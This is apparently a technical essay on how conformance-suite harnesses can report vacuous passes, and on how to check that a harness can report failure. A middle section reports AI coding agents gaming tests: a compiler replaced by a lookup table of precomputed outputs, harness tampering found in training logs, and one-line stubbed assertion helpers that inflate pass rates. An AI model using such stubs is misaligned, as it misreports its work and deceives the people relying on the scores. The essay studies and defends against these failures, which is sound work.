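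A validator that always answers "valid" would pass every test marked true and fail every test marked false, so mixing the expected answers catches the simplest faulty implementation. It doesn't catch a faulty comparison in the runner. If the runner calls the validator but never checks its answer, every test passes unless the validator crashes or hangs. Such a runner tests less than a Lua suite with an empty `assert`, because a Lua implementation still has to parse and run each test as a program.

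The runner can also lose the tests. An example in JSONSchex's *Test Suite Coverage Guide*, from the documentation of a validator for the Elixir language, ends with this line:

```elixir
assert result.passed == result.total
```

If the runner loaded an empty list of tests, both numbers would be 0 and the assertion would succeed. A second assertion that `result.total` is greater than 0 would prevent this. JSONSchex handles deliberate omissions more carefully. Its documentation names the excluded file and states that passing the other tests does not imply complete support for schemas that mix versions of the standard.

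JSON Schema implementers can leave the comparison to Bowtie, a separate tool that runs many validators through a common input and output protocol and collects their results. Each validator needs only a small adapter.

html5lib-tests has the same division of work for HTML parsers. A tree-construction test consists of a piece of HTML, a list of the expected parse errors and a text version of the resulting tree. The implementer writes the code that prints the parser's tree in this format and compares the two texts. The smallest stub is again a comparison that always agrees, and only a crash or a hang would then fail.

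The expected errors provide a weaker check even when the comparison works. html5lib's *Tree Construction Tests* requires one line per parse error but gives no meaning to the wording, so a parser could report the wrong errors and still match the expected count. The stricter format in html5lib's *Tokenizer tests* gives a code, a line and a column for each error.

Users of the data have added safeguards to their own runners. push-f's tokenizer test for a Rust parser stops with an error if it finds no test files. Mozilla tells its developers to list any test that Firefox's engine fails as an exception instead of deleting it. The list keeps known failures visible, so the parser can't appear to improve just because failing tests were removed.

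### A separate process for Protocol Buffers

Protocol Buffers is Google's format for exchanging structured data between programs, with libraries in many languages. Its conformance suite includes a working runner. In the source comments, the runner is called the tester and the implementation the testee. The tester holds all the test cases and their expected output. It starts the testee as a child process, sends each request through a pipe and checks the reply.

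An implementer still has to write a small program around the library under test. According to the Protocol Buffers README, this program only needs to read standard input and write standard output, and the C++ version is 150 lines long. The program never reports whether a test passed. If it returned nothing, or the same reply to every request, the tester would find that the output was wrong.

The Protocol Buffers interface defines each request as a Protocol Buffers message, so an implementation that can't decode messages will have trouble reading the requests. But if a test asks for a message in the same format it arrived in, a testee could give an acceptable answer by copying the input without decoding it. Tests that require conversion to JSON and tests with invalid input would catch this.

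The smallest stub that avoids every failure in the Protocol Buffers suite skips every request. The suite allows skipping because one of the Protocol Buffers formats is internal to Google, and other implementations can't be expected to support it. A testee that skipped everything would pass no tests, but a report that gave only the number of failures would make it look perfect.

The project also offers an in-process version for environments such as iOS apps, where starting a child process may be difficult. The suite still does the comparison, but a fault in the implementation could corrupt memory that the tester uses. Even with separate processes, the tester might miss an error in code that it shares with the implementation. This can happen when the C++ library is under test, because the tester is also a C++ program.

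| Suite | Where the check runs | Smallest stub that empties it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | the language's own `assert` | `assert` returns its arguments | a test of `assert(false)` stops the run; "final OK" must appear |
| Luau | the language's own `assert` | `assert` returns its arguments | an `if` statement first checks that `assert(false)` fails |
| Raku's roast | the Test module supplied with the compiler | `ok` and similar functions always print "ok" | a plan can fix the number of checks |
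| ruby/spec | MSpec, which the tested Ruby executes | `should` accepts every comparison | MSpec uses only simple language features |
| Perl's earliest core tests | `if` and `print` in each test | an `if` that never runs its block | basic tests come first and can stop the run |
| GCC's executable torture tests | the compiled program | `abort` returns | a linker error reveals some missed optimisations |
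| WebAssembly | usually the implementer's runner | `assert_return` ignores the result | the toolkit appears to test its own runner's failure reports |
| JSON Schema Test Suite | the implementer's comparison | the comparison always agrees | Bowtie can collect the results instead |
| html5lib-tests | the implementer's comparison | the comparison always agrees | some users' runners reject an empty set of tests |
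| Protocol Buffers | the suite's own process | the testee skips every request, which avoids failures but earns no passes | the tester holds the expected output and checks each reply |

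## Coding agents that write both the implementation and its harness

A coding agent is an AI model that edits files and runs commands until it has finished a task. An agent that writes both a JavaScript engine and its test harness, with a pass rate as its goal, also decides how strictly to check its own work.

### The cheapest way to raise a pass rate

Implementing a feature such as regular expressions can take thousands of lines of code and only helps pass the tests that use it, while emptying a helper takes one line and makes every test that failed only because of that helper pass.

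giles recorded 115 passes and 128 failed assertions in 300 tests of the rose-ash engine. Empty helpers would have raised its score from 38% to as much as 81%, although some of the 128 tests would probably have run into other errors further on.

A stub is also hard to remove, because restoring the real helper lowers the score by as much as the stub raised it. An agent that must never let the pass rate drop therefore has a reason to keep the stub. Human developers see the same drop, but they also hear from users whose programs break, while an agent working alone for a few hours gets no such complaints.

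This argument shows that an agent has an opportunity and a reason to cheat, but not how often it does. Developers also train models to do what the user means, and a clear instruction to leave the harness alone may often be enough to prevent cheating. But in some set-ups, a search program uses the model to generate many versions of the code and keeps the one with the highest score, so the model doesn't make the final choice.

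*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to write a C compiler. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the tests that Codex could see and 43% of a hidden set. Another version contained no compiler. Codex had run the visible test programs through GCC in advance and stored their output in a 2,900-line table, where the "compiler" looked up each program. The search program kept this version, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

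Cheating on test262 could take much less code than the lookup table, which had to contain the right output for each program. An ordinary test262 test passes if the engine exits without an error.

### Temporary stubs, mistakes and tampering

Suppose that a reviewer finds this line in a harness that an agent wrote:

```js
assert.throws = function () {};
```

The agent may have written its own helper on the first day to start running tests of other features. It may have planned to load the official helper afterwards but loaded the files in the wrong order. Or it may have seen a group of tests fail and emptied the helper to make them pass. The engine gets the same score in each case, so the reviewer needs other evidence to tell which happened.

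Openly labeling a stub as a placeholder is a good sign that it is temporary. The commit message for the first version of rose-ash's *test262-runner* describes the runner and the scoreboard as placeholders, reports a score of 0 out of 8, and lists fixing the runner as the next task. The score of 0 also makes it unlikely that the placeholder was meant to inflate results. Later versions ran hundreds of tests, and giles credited Claude Opus 4.7 as co-author of one of those versions.

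A harness fault that makes a correct engine fail is almost certainly a mistake, because nobody gains from it. A fault that makes a wrong engine pass might be deliberate, but it could also be a mistake. An agent investigates failures, so it tends to find the faults that lower its score and miss the ones that raise it. After weeks of honest debugging, most of the faults left in a harness could be ones that help the engine.

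Tampering is easiest to recognise when a change fits particular tests too closely to be an accident. Nobody writes a table of test programs and their answers by mistake, nor would anyone accidentally write an `assert.throws` that skips its check only for certain file names. An empty helper could be a mistake, so the reviewer would need the agent's log of commands and edits. If the agent saw a `RangeError` test fail, emptied the helper and then reported that the engine now raises `RangeError` correctly, the change is unlikely to be a mistake. An agent that made the same change but mentioned the empty helper in its report would have taken a shortcut without hiding it.

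Reading logs and code by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code the answers or edit the test files. They compared hidden tests, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edited test files, and verified the results against human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little. But an undocumented stub in an unfinished project is ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues also cite another benchmark, in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the exploits in a collection of 517 agent logs.

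### The runner in the "we" browser project

The test262 runner in *we (web engine)* is a useful case to apply these criteria to. The project exists to explore the limits of Claude, so Claude presumably wrote the runner. The April 2026 version on the project's `js-vm` branch decides each verdict in a few lines of Rust, condensed here:

```rust
let result = we_js::evaluate(&source);
if meta.negative_phase_parse {
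    match result { Err(_) => PASS, Ok(_) => FAIL }
} else {
    match result { Ok(_) => PASS, Err(_) => FAIL }
}
```

`source` is the text of the test file with nothing added, and `result` is `Err` if the engine reported an error of any kind.

With these lines, the `$DONOTEVALUATE()` call in tests for syntax errors makes the tests pass when they should fail. An engine that doesn't check for the syntax error reaches the call and raises a `ReferenceError`, because nothing has defined the function. The runner accepts any error, so the test passes. Loading `sta.js` wouldn't help, because the real function also throws.

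An engine thus passes such a test whether or not it detects the syntax error, so these passes are vacuous.

Most of the runner's other faults lower the score or hide it:

| What the runner does | Effect |
|---|---|
| Accepts any error in a test that should fail during parsing | raises the score of an engine that misses syntax errors |
| Expects tests of run-time errors to end without one | lowers a correct engine's score and raises that of an engine that misses the error |
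| Loads no assertion helpers | lowers the score, because most positive tests call one |
| Reads each test's list of required features but doesn't use it | lowers the score, because tests of features that the engine lacks count as failures |
| Skips asynchronous tests and modules | removes them from both passes and failures |
| Never compares the totals with a target | leaves the score alone, but the Rust test passes whatever it is |
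| Returns early if the test files are missing | produces no score, and the Rust test still passes |

The last two faults are worse in practice than they look in the code, because `cargo test` by default hides whatever a passing test prints. Someone who runs the command given in the comment at the top of the file, `cargo test -p we-js --test test262`, sees that one test has passed, but not the score or the message about missing files. Wrong answers can't make the Rust test fail, though a crash inside the engine still could, unless `evaluate` catches it.

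The runner does much less than its instructions required. The task description in *Test262 test harness and initial pass rate* (pierrelf.com) specifies working assertion helpers, correct handling of negative tests, support for asynchronous tests, and a rule to skip tests of unimplemented features. The runner already reads much of the metadata needed for this but does not use it.

This looks like unfinished work, not tampering. An agent that wanted a higher score would have started with the assertion helpers, because without them a correct engine fails most positive tests. The agent also disclosed its shortcuts in the comments, writing that the runner skips asynchronous tests and modules "for now" and that any error counts as a pass. Later versions may have fixed all of this, but until then, anyone relying on the passing result would have learned almost nothing about the engine.

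The task description also specifies a weaker `assert` than the official one. Its version throws "if falsy", while the official helper throws unless the value is exactly `true`. A harness written to that description would accept an engine that returned 1 where a test requires `true`. Having the agent write such helpers creates this risk for no obvious benefit, since test262 already supplies them as ordinary JavaScript.

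### JSSE's 100%

JSSE is a Rust engine that pmatos had an agent write. pmatos created the repository in late January 2026, and two months later JSSE reportedly passed all 99,020 runs of 51,525 test files from four folders, including the ones for internationalization and older browser features. It passed 2,762 of 2,808 runs in the separate `staging` folder, for a combined pass rate of 99.95%. Unlike the "we" runner, JSSE's runner runs files in both modes and doesn't skip asynchronous tests or modules.

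The best evidence that this runner can report failure comes from other engines. On 10 March, pmatos used it to test Node.js 25.8.0 and Boa 0.21, another JavaScript engine written in Rust:

| Engine | Runs attempted | Passes | Failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSSE | 101,234 | 101,044 | 190 | 99.81% |
| Boa | 91,986 | 83,260 | 8,726 | 90.51% |
| Node.js | 91,187 | 79,201 | 11,986 | 86.86% |

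Three quarters of Node's failures (8,980) were tests of Temporal, a date and time library that Node 25 doesn't include. A runner that accepted everything would have marked these tests as passed, so this runner can fail an engine for lacking a feature, at least when the engine is Node.

The failures of Node and Boa don't show whether the runner treats JSSE as strictly as it treats them, or whether JSSE's own host functions are stubs. For Node, the runner uses an adapter that can't run modules and provides a basic JavaScript version of `$262.agent`. Boa handles the agent tests internally, and JSSE may do so too.

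The comparison also contains two discrepancies. pmatos says that all three engines ran the same revision of the suite with the same rules for counting runs, but JSSE attempted about 9,200 more runs than Boa. The `staging` folder can account for fewer than a third of these. The list of supported features also marks two parts of the internationalization library as partial, even though JSSE reportedly passes every test in that folder. The list is most likely out of date, since it also leaves out basic objects such as `Date` and `Math`.

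The list includes `Test262Error` as a function built into the engine, although `sta.js` defines it and ordinary programs never use it. The built-in version is harmless if the runner loads `sta.js`, whose definition replaces it. But its presence means the engine contains code specific to the test suite, so a reviewer should check whether anything else in the engine behaves differently when that suite is running.

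pmatos publishes the commands needed to repeat the run. Anyone who uses them can confirm that the reported numbers are real, but would be relying on the same runner. A rerun with an independent runner and unmodified copies of `assert.js` and `sta.js` would test more. Suppose that it gave 99.5% on the whole suite. The engine would then fail about 510 of the 101,828 runs, compared with the 46 that pmatos reports. So small a difference would rule out a large inflation by the agent's runner or by altered helpers. The extra failures could come from leniency in the original runner, but also from a shorter timeout or a newer revision of the tests, and only a list of the failing tests could separate these explanations.

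Even then, the engine would still execute the official helpers and might supply its own `$262`, so faults in how it does either could affect both runs equally. A rerun also wouldn't show how well JSSE runs programs from outside the suite, since test262 is public and the agent could consult every test while it worked.

### What hidden tests reveal

Zhao and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure the difference between passing known tests and building a working system. It has 30 tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent receives a specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features without adding requirements. If s_val is the pass rate on the visible tests and s_test the pass rate on the hidden ones, the gap is

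Δ = s_val − s_test

Agents almost always scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but the gap was often large. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had average gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the search program chose between versions. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though this trend explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

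One of the tasks is to write a JavaScript engine in C, with a 60,000-line reference implementation, 130 visible tests and 72 hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues discuss the C compiler and an SQL database in detail but not the JavaScript engine, so the only evidence about it is weak evidence from the general trend.

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap", after the term for getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The name suggests more intent than most of their examples support. Deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare. More often, agents wrote each feature separately and never connected them. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had added. An agent that tried hard to combine the features but lacked the skill would produce the same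 gap.

Showing agents more of the difficult tests had mixed results, which also suggests that lack of skill is part of the problem. When the visible tests included combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task.

The most instructive example for conformance suites is *Claude's C Compiler*, a 186,000-line Rust program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision and against GCC's torture tests. According to Zhao and colleagues, it passes all 900-plus of those tests. Its developers did not build it for this benchmark, on which it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted invalid ones that GCC rejects, such as a program with a `break` outside any loop.

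The published totals imply that the compiler failed about 50 of the 299 hidden tests. At most seven of these were valid programs, so it must have accepted at least 43 of the 61 invalid ones, with no stub involved. The torture tests that guided its development check that valid programs give the right result but don't check that the compiler rejects invalid ones. If anything, the 83.3% pass rate overstates the compiler's performance, because 150 of the hidden tests came from the torture suite itself.

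### When agents write the checks

The agents in that experiment didn't write the tests that judged them. *SpecGuardBench* measures how well agents write checks when their score doesn't depend on how lenient those checks are, so it gives some idea of how common honest mistakes are.

In each of 291 tasks, an agent receives one requirement from a Python project and a reference implementation. It writes checks for the requirement and a set of inputs to run them on. The researchers then run the checks on a correct implementation, on one that violates the requirement, and on at least one alternative that differs from the reference but meets the requirement. The checks are faithful if they reject the violating implementation and accept the others.

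The four agents caught the violation in 65% to 82% of tasks, but their checks also rejected a valid implementation in 15% to 27%. These false alarms account for 42% to 60% of each agent's failures. The rest are missed violations, which matter more here because a stubbed check has a similar effect. To find out whether the agents had just chosen poor inputs, the researchers substituted inputs known to expose the violation. For Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about three quarters of the missed violations remained, so the checks themselves were usually too weak.

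In the main experiment, the reference was correct. An agent that has just written an engine has no such reference, because its own code may be wrong. The researchers simulated this by repeating 100 of the tasks with the faulty implementation as the reference:

| Model | Caught the violation, correct reference | Caught the violation, faulty reference | Rejected the correct code, correct reference | Rejected the correct code, faulty reference |
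|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 83% | 78% | 4% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 33% | 4% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 67% | 15% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% | 44% | 0% | 12% |

The agents had instructions to follow the requirement, not the reference. When a check rejected the faulty reference, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always concluded the check was wrong and changed it. An agent that writes both an engine and its helpers faces the same decision whenever a test fails. It could loosen a correct check because it sincerely believes the engine is right.

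These results mean that a weak check in an agent's harness is poor evidence of tampering, because agents write many weak checks without being rewarded for it. The percentages don't predict how often an agent would write a bad `assert.throws`, because the researchers selected violations that the projects' existing tests had missed, which makes the tasks harder than average, and because the official helper is a short function that an agent can copy.

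### Rewards that a model can game during training

None of these projects and studies documents a coding agent emptying the body of `assert.throws` in a conformance suite. The closest evidence is from bug fixing in existing software, where researchers have measured more general kinds of interference with tests by agents.

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes an automated review of how Qwen-Turbo, one of Alibaba's language models, attempted such tasks during training. The review flagged tampering with the evaluation harness in 8.25% of attempts and with the tests' expected results in 3.69%. Attempts with harness tampering passed 41.47% of the time, compared with 59.99% of all attempts. The Qwen Team had already closed some known loopholes, which may be why attempts with tampering passed less often. A model may also tamper more often when it is stuck on a hard task, so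 the lower pass rate doesn't prove that tampering doesn't help.

Looking up an existing solution was more successful. The review found it in 4.32% of attempts, and 72.34% of those passed. If reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing the tests, it makes the model more likely to repeat any shortcut that leads to a pass.

The Qwen Team tested a remedy by training the model with and without a monitor that read the log of each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. The monitor mainly looked for attempts to find the original fix, for example in the project's later history. The table gives averages over three benchmarks. The last row is the sum of the other two:

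| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with no flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Someone who saw only the totals would choose the model trained without the monitor, although it solved far fewer tasks legitimately. The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the monitor also decided which passes counted as legitimate, so a model could have learned to avoid detection instead of avoiding shortcuts. The Qwen Team tried to limit this by having another agent look for new shortcuts and adding them to the monitor's list during training.

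According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, other experiments support the same conclusion. In one, a set of training examples with only 1% cheating was enough to cause severe cheating in later reinforcement learning. In another, reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. An earlier version of their own study, printed as an appendix, tested the effect of having a model review its own work after each improvement in the visible score. The share of GPU programming tasks with only apparent gains fell from 78.5% to 59.1%, but on a set of algorithm problems that share rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.

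EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to produce this behaviour using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers had expected, and Qwen models learned it very slowly unless the instructions told them to look for exploits. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalised from examples of cheating much more readily. The slow learning doesn't necessarily conflict with the Qwen Team's results, since copying an existing fix may be easier to discover than an exploit in a self-contained problem. The results suggest that the amount of cheating depends heavily on the model and the shortcuts available to it.

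Defenders of agent-built software can also point to runs on hardened suites, where the agent can't reach the evaluator and nobody has noticed any gaming. These runs are reassuring about their own scores, but they are weaker evidence of how often agents cheat, because a small number of runs could all be clean even if the rate were appreciable. If an agent cheated in 3% of runs, 100 independent runs would still all be clean about 5% of the time. Hardening also removes the benefit of stubbing out a checking function, so an agent that leaves the harness alone on a hardened suite might still stub one out in a project where it also writes the test runner.

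## Checking that a harness is able to report failure

An empty helper has the same effect on a score whether an agent wrote it by mistake or on purpose, so a reviewer can test the harness without first working out the agent's intentions. The reviewer can give the harness something that should fail and see whether it reports a failure. This test has to happen before anyone relies on the score, because the score looks normal whether or not the harness can report failure.

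### Tests of the helpers

Test262 has a directory of tests for its own helpers, `test/harness`. A typical one is the V8 project's *assert-notsamevalue-nan.js* (2015), which checks that `assert.notSameValue` throws an error when both of its arguments are NaN. An older version works like this, with the variables renamed and the messages shortened:

```js
var caught = false;
try {
  assert.notSameValue(NaN, NaN);
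} catch (error) {
  caught = true;
  if (error.constructor !== Test262Error)
    $ERROR('wrong error type');
}
if (!caught)
  $ERROR('no error was thrown');
```

If `assert.notSameValue` works, the `catch` block sets `caught` to true and checks the error's type. If the helper is empty, the call returns normally, `caught` stays false, and the last line reports the fault. The test uses `try`, `catch` and `if` for this check, so the check doesn't depend on `assert.notSameValue` working correctly.

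The test does need a harness function to report its result, though. In that version of the suite it used `$ERROR`, which the helpers also depended on, so an empty `$ERROR` disables both the helper and its test. `assert.notSameValue` detects the two NaNs but throws nothing, so `caught` stays false. The test then calls `$ERROR` again, and the script ends without an error.

Another file tests `$ERROR` and should have caught this. It used to end with a plain `throw` statement, which would have exposed an empty `$ERROR`. Waldron's *Fix all test/harness/*.js tests (#1068)* replaced that statement with a call to `$ERROR` to report that `$ERROR` had not thrown. The commit message lists 147 self-tests passing in each of three JavaScript shells, but all three had a working `$ERROR`, so the change made no difference there. Newer helpers no longer depend on `$ERROR`.

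A file from Mozilla (2017), `assert-throws-early-incorrect-ctor.js`, uses one helper to test another. The helper under test, `assert.throws.early`, takes a string of code and checks that the engine rejects it with a given type of error before running it. The file names the wrong type on purpose:

```js
assert.throws(Test262Error, () => {
  assert.throws.early(SyntaxError, "1 = 1;");
});
```

At the time, `1 = 1` had to raise a `ReferenceError`, so `assert.throws.early` should report a failure and `assert.throws` should catch it. If `assert.throws` does nothing, the callback never runs, and the file passes whether or not `assert.throws.early` works. If `assert.throws` accepts any error, the file passes even when `assert.throws.early` is missing, because calling a missing function raises a `TypeError`. The file also starts by replacing `$ERROR` with a version that throws, so it can't detect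 that the host's own `$ERROR` is empty.

A test of a helper should not rely on that same helper to report the result. Using `assert.throws` to test `assert.throws.early` is reasonable if something else has already tested `assert.throws`, and test262 has a file that does this with `try` and a flag. The test of `$ERROR` had no such independent check once it relied on `$ERROR` to report the result.

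Together, the self-tests should catch all four weak versions of `assert.throws` shown earlier. One file requires the helper to report a callback that throws nothing, another requires it to reject an error with the wrong constructor, and a third requires it to reject an error that has the right name but comes from another realm. The third file should also detect a `createRealm` that returns the current realm, because the two constructors would then be the same object and the helper would accept the error.

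The self-tests are short and quick to run, but a scored run can easily leave them out. Seconds_0, for example, used tests only from the `language` and `built-ins` folders. Even when they are included, most of the self-tests are ordinary positive tests, so they end cleanly and pass if the engine's errors never reach the runner.

### Tests that must fail

A must-fail test covers that gap by breaking a rule without declaring the expected error in its metadata. A working harness reports this as a failure, so a pass means something is wrong with the harness or the runner. A negative test, by contrast, declares the error and passes if the engine raises it.

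Web Platform Tests has a directory of such files for its test262 integration, `infrastructure/test262`. It contains 20 test files, none longer than 188 bytes. Judging by their names and descriptions, 12 of them should end in something other than a pass:

| Kind of test | Should pass | Should not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | `basic` | `basic-failure`, `error`, `unexpected-error` |
| Strict mode | `strict` | `strict-failure`, `strict-error` |
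| Module | `module` | `module-failure`, `module-error` |
| Asynchronous | `async` | `async-failure`, `async-error`, `timeout` |
| Negative | `negative`, `negative-parse`, `negative-early`, `negative-resolution` | `negative-failure`, `negative-error` |

The set includes files that should pass because a harness that failed everything would also give the right result on the other 12. Each kind of test needs its own files because the errors reach the runner by different routes. A fault that loses only the errors from modules would show up only in `module-failure`, `module-error` and `negative-resolution`, which is also a module. `negative-error` throws a different error from the one it declares, so it would detect a runner that accepts any error, as the "we" browser project's runner does for syntax tests.

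Web Platform Tests keeps expected results in metadata files, separate from the tests. A line such as `expected: FAIL` marks a known failure, and the runner reports any result that differs from the expected one as unexpected. Browser vendors use the same kind of file to list their known bugs. For them, an unexpected pass is usually good news, because it means somebody has fixed a bug. Anyone who hides unexpected passes for that reason also hides the warning that a must-fail test gives when it passes.

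A developer with a new runner can write a useful set in a few minutes. Each of these lines needs its own file, because the first error ends a script:

```js
assert.sameValue(1, 2);
assert.sameValue(0, -0);
assert.throws(RangeError, function () {});
assert.throws(RangeError, function () { throw new TypeError(); });
asyncTest(function () { return Promise.reject(new Test262Error()); });
```

The first line catches an empty `assert.sameValue`, and the second catches one that compares with `===`. The third catches an `assert.throws` that is empty or ignores the result, and the fourth catches one that accepts any error. The last line, which needs the `async` flag, sends its failure through a promise, so it catches an engine that loses the reason for a rejection. A test that called `$DONE` directly with an error would miss that fault. The first four lines also catch an engine that always exits with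 status 0, if the runner relies on the exit status.

Must-fail tests can't reveal a fault they don't trigger, such as a string comparison that stops at the first zero character. They also offer little protection against deliberate cheating if the agent can see them, because a harness could treat those few files correctly and the rest leniently. A reviewer who suspects cheating should write new must-fail tests after the agent has finished.

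### Implementations that are known to be wrong

A harness can also be checked by leaving the tests alone and running them on an implementation that should fail them. The simplest candidates are an empty program and a program that rejects everything, each a few lines of code. An empty program passed about 79% of the cases in Seconds_0's contest under the early rules. Running both programs shows which positive and negative tests can be passed without doing any of the work, but it can't reveal a weak assertion, because neither program runs one.

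In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) made this check a routine step in building their benchmark. Each of its 200 tasks asks an AI model to rebuild a program, such as the database SQLite, from its documentation and a copy that the model can run but not read. A coding agent wrote about four fifths of the nearly 249,000 tests and collected the rest from the projects' own suites. To be usable, a test had to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy one.

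The dummy initially passed an average of 18.5% of a task's tests. This fell to 3.7% after the agent revised its tests in response to the results of both runs and warnings about weak assertions. Yang and colleagues then removed any tests that the dummy still passed. Four AI models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the revised tests, and their ranking didn't change. The researchers take the unchanged ranking as confirmation that the assertions had become stricter, but the ranking could also have stayed the same if the tests had become harder for some other reason.

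Removing every test that a dummy passes would not have worked for test262 under the early rules, because a dummy passed most of the suite. It can also remove valid tests, since the correct output is sometimes nothing, for example when a user asks a program to run silently. Seconds_0 kept the tests and used a random string to change what counted as a pass.

For a new feature in an existing project, the natural dummy is the version without the feature. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, describe a system that audits the solutions AI agents submit to coding benchmarks. It runs each benchmark's tests on the unmodified project, which they call the "null world", and discounts any test that already passes there. On a JavaScript engine, the same check would expose the `WeakSet` test that passes because calling the missing `has` method raises the expected error.

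Testing the assertions requires an implementation that is nearly correct. For example, a reviewer can take an engine that passes the `String.fromCodePoint` test and remove its check for numbers above 0x10FFFF. The result must then change from pass to fail. If it doesn't, either the test doesn't cover this rule or the harness isn't reporting the failure.

Mutation testing does this on a larger scale. A tool makes many small changes to a program, one at a time, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or deleting a line, and reruns the tests after each one. If at least one test fails, the tests have "killed" the change; otherwise the change has survived. With N changes, of which K were killed and E make no difference to the program's behaviour, the mutation score is

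K / (N − E)

The result is harder to interpret for test262, because the engine also runs the helpers. A change to the code for `===` could stop `assert.sameValue` from reporting failures. If the tests still pass after a change, they may not cover that part of the engine, or the change may have disabled the checks. Running the helpers' self-tests on the changed engine can help distinguish these two cases.

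Mutation testing is also slow. If one run of the suite takes five minutes, testing 1,000 changes takes about three and a half days. Yao and colleagues limit the changes to files that the AI agent edited, and say to test a sample if the suite is too slow.

Checking only the harness takes far fewer planted bugs. If a harness misses a share p of bugs like the planted ones, it catches all n planted bugs with probability (1 − p)^n. A harness that missed 10% would catch 30 out of 30 only about 4% of the time, so a perfect result on 30 bugs is fairly good evidence that the harness misses less than 10% of such bugs. The calculation doesn't cover kinds of bugs that nobody planted.

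### Counting the assertions that run

Some vacuous passes show up in an ordinary run, without anyone deliberately breaking anything, because the test's assertions never execute. Researchers call such a test a rotten green test (green is the usual colour for a pass). *Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* (2023) traces the problem to the common assumption in test harnesses that a test has passed unless it reports a failure. The same assumption applies by default in Test262.

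In *Rotten Green Tests* (2019), Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues looked for such tests in mature projects written in the Pharo programming language. They found 294 among 19,905 tests, or about 1.5%, and some had gone unnoticed for at least five years. Their tool, DrTest, finds the places where a test calls an assertion or a helper, then checks which of those calls take place when the test runs.

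Martinez, Etien and colleagues (2019), in *RTj*, applied the method to Java. They chose 67 popular projects from GitHub, each with more than 1,000 stars and 100 forks. Their tool lists the assertions and helper calls in every test, records which lines execute, and labels the tests in which some of those calls were never reached. This took between 1 and 20 minutes per project. The tool reported 427 rotten tests in 26 of the projects:

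| Category | Tests | Projects | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent | 253 | 18 | the assertions are inside an `if` whose condition is false |
| Fully rotten | 110 | 16 | the assertion is in a loop over an empty list |
| Skip | 48 | 6 | the test returns before it reaches the assertions |
| Missed fail | 16 | 6 | the author wrote `assertTrue(false)` instead of calling `fail()` |

One project, OptaPlanner, accounts for 111 of the 427 tests. The tool labels missed fails without checking whether the line ran, so only 411 tests strictly fit the definition. Martinez and colleagues don't say how many tests they examined, so their result can't be compared with the 1.5% for Pharo. Some unexecuted assertions are harmless, as in a test that has one branch for Java 9 and another for other versions. But Aranega, Delplanque and colleagues (2021), in *Rotten green tests in Java, Pharo and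 Python*, found real bugs that rotten tests had hidden.

These tools would not notice an empty `assert.sameValue`, because they only check that it was called. They could detect an empty `assert.throws` or `asyncTest` indirectly, because the stub never runs its callback and so skips any assertions inside.

Test262 doesn't specify how many assertions each test should execute, but a reviewer could add a counter to each helper and run the tests on a mature engine to find out. If a new engine passed a test with a lower count, the reviewer would need to investigate. For example, V8's test of detached buffers repeats its assertion for every kind of typed array, so an engine whose loop stopped after the first kind could pass with a count of one. The counter has to be outside the code that an agent can edit. Counts may legitimately differ for tests with the `non-deterministic` flag.

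The author of a test can also declare the number in advance, as in a Raku test file that starts with a plan. In the Test Anything Protocol (TAP), a text format for test results, a plan looks like this:

```
1..3
ok 1 - accepts the highest code point
ok 2 - rejects the next number
```

The first line is the plan, which sets the expected number of results at three. Only two arrived, so a program that reads this output reports a failure, even though both results are "ok". A plan catches a script that stops early or a callback that never runs, but whoever adds a check must also update the number. A plan doesn't catch the stubbed `ok` function described for Raku.

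### Changing the expected answer

Engineers who verify hardware designs ran into vacuous passes in the 1990s. They use model checking, in which a program examines every state a design can reach and determines whether a stated property holds. A typical property is that an acknowledgement eventually follows every request. If the design never sends a request, the property holds whether or not acknowledgements work.

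Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (1997) reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* that typically about 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the property or the model of the design's surroundings.

Let M be the design, φ the property and ψ a part of φ. The part ψ does not affect φ in M if replacing ψ with any other formula never changes whether M satisfies φ. M satisfies φ vacuously if φ holds in M and at least one part of φ does not affect it.

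Nobody can try every replacement, but Kupferman and Vardi (1999), in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking*, showed that one is enough for a part that occurs once. The replacement is "false" if that makes the property harder to satisfy, and "true" otherwise. In the example, the two properties to check are:

- after every request, an acknowledgement eventually follows
- after every request, false

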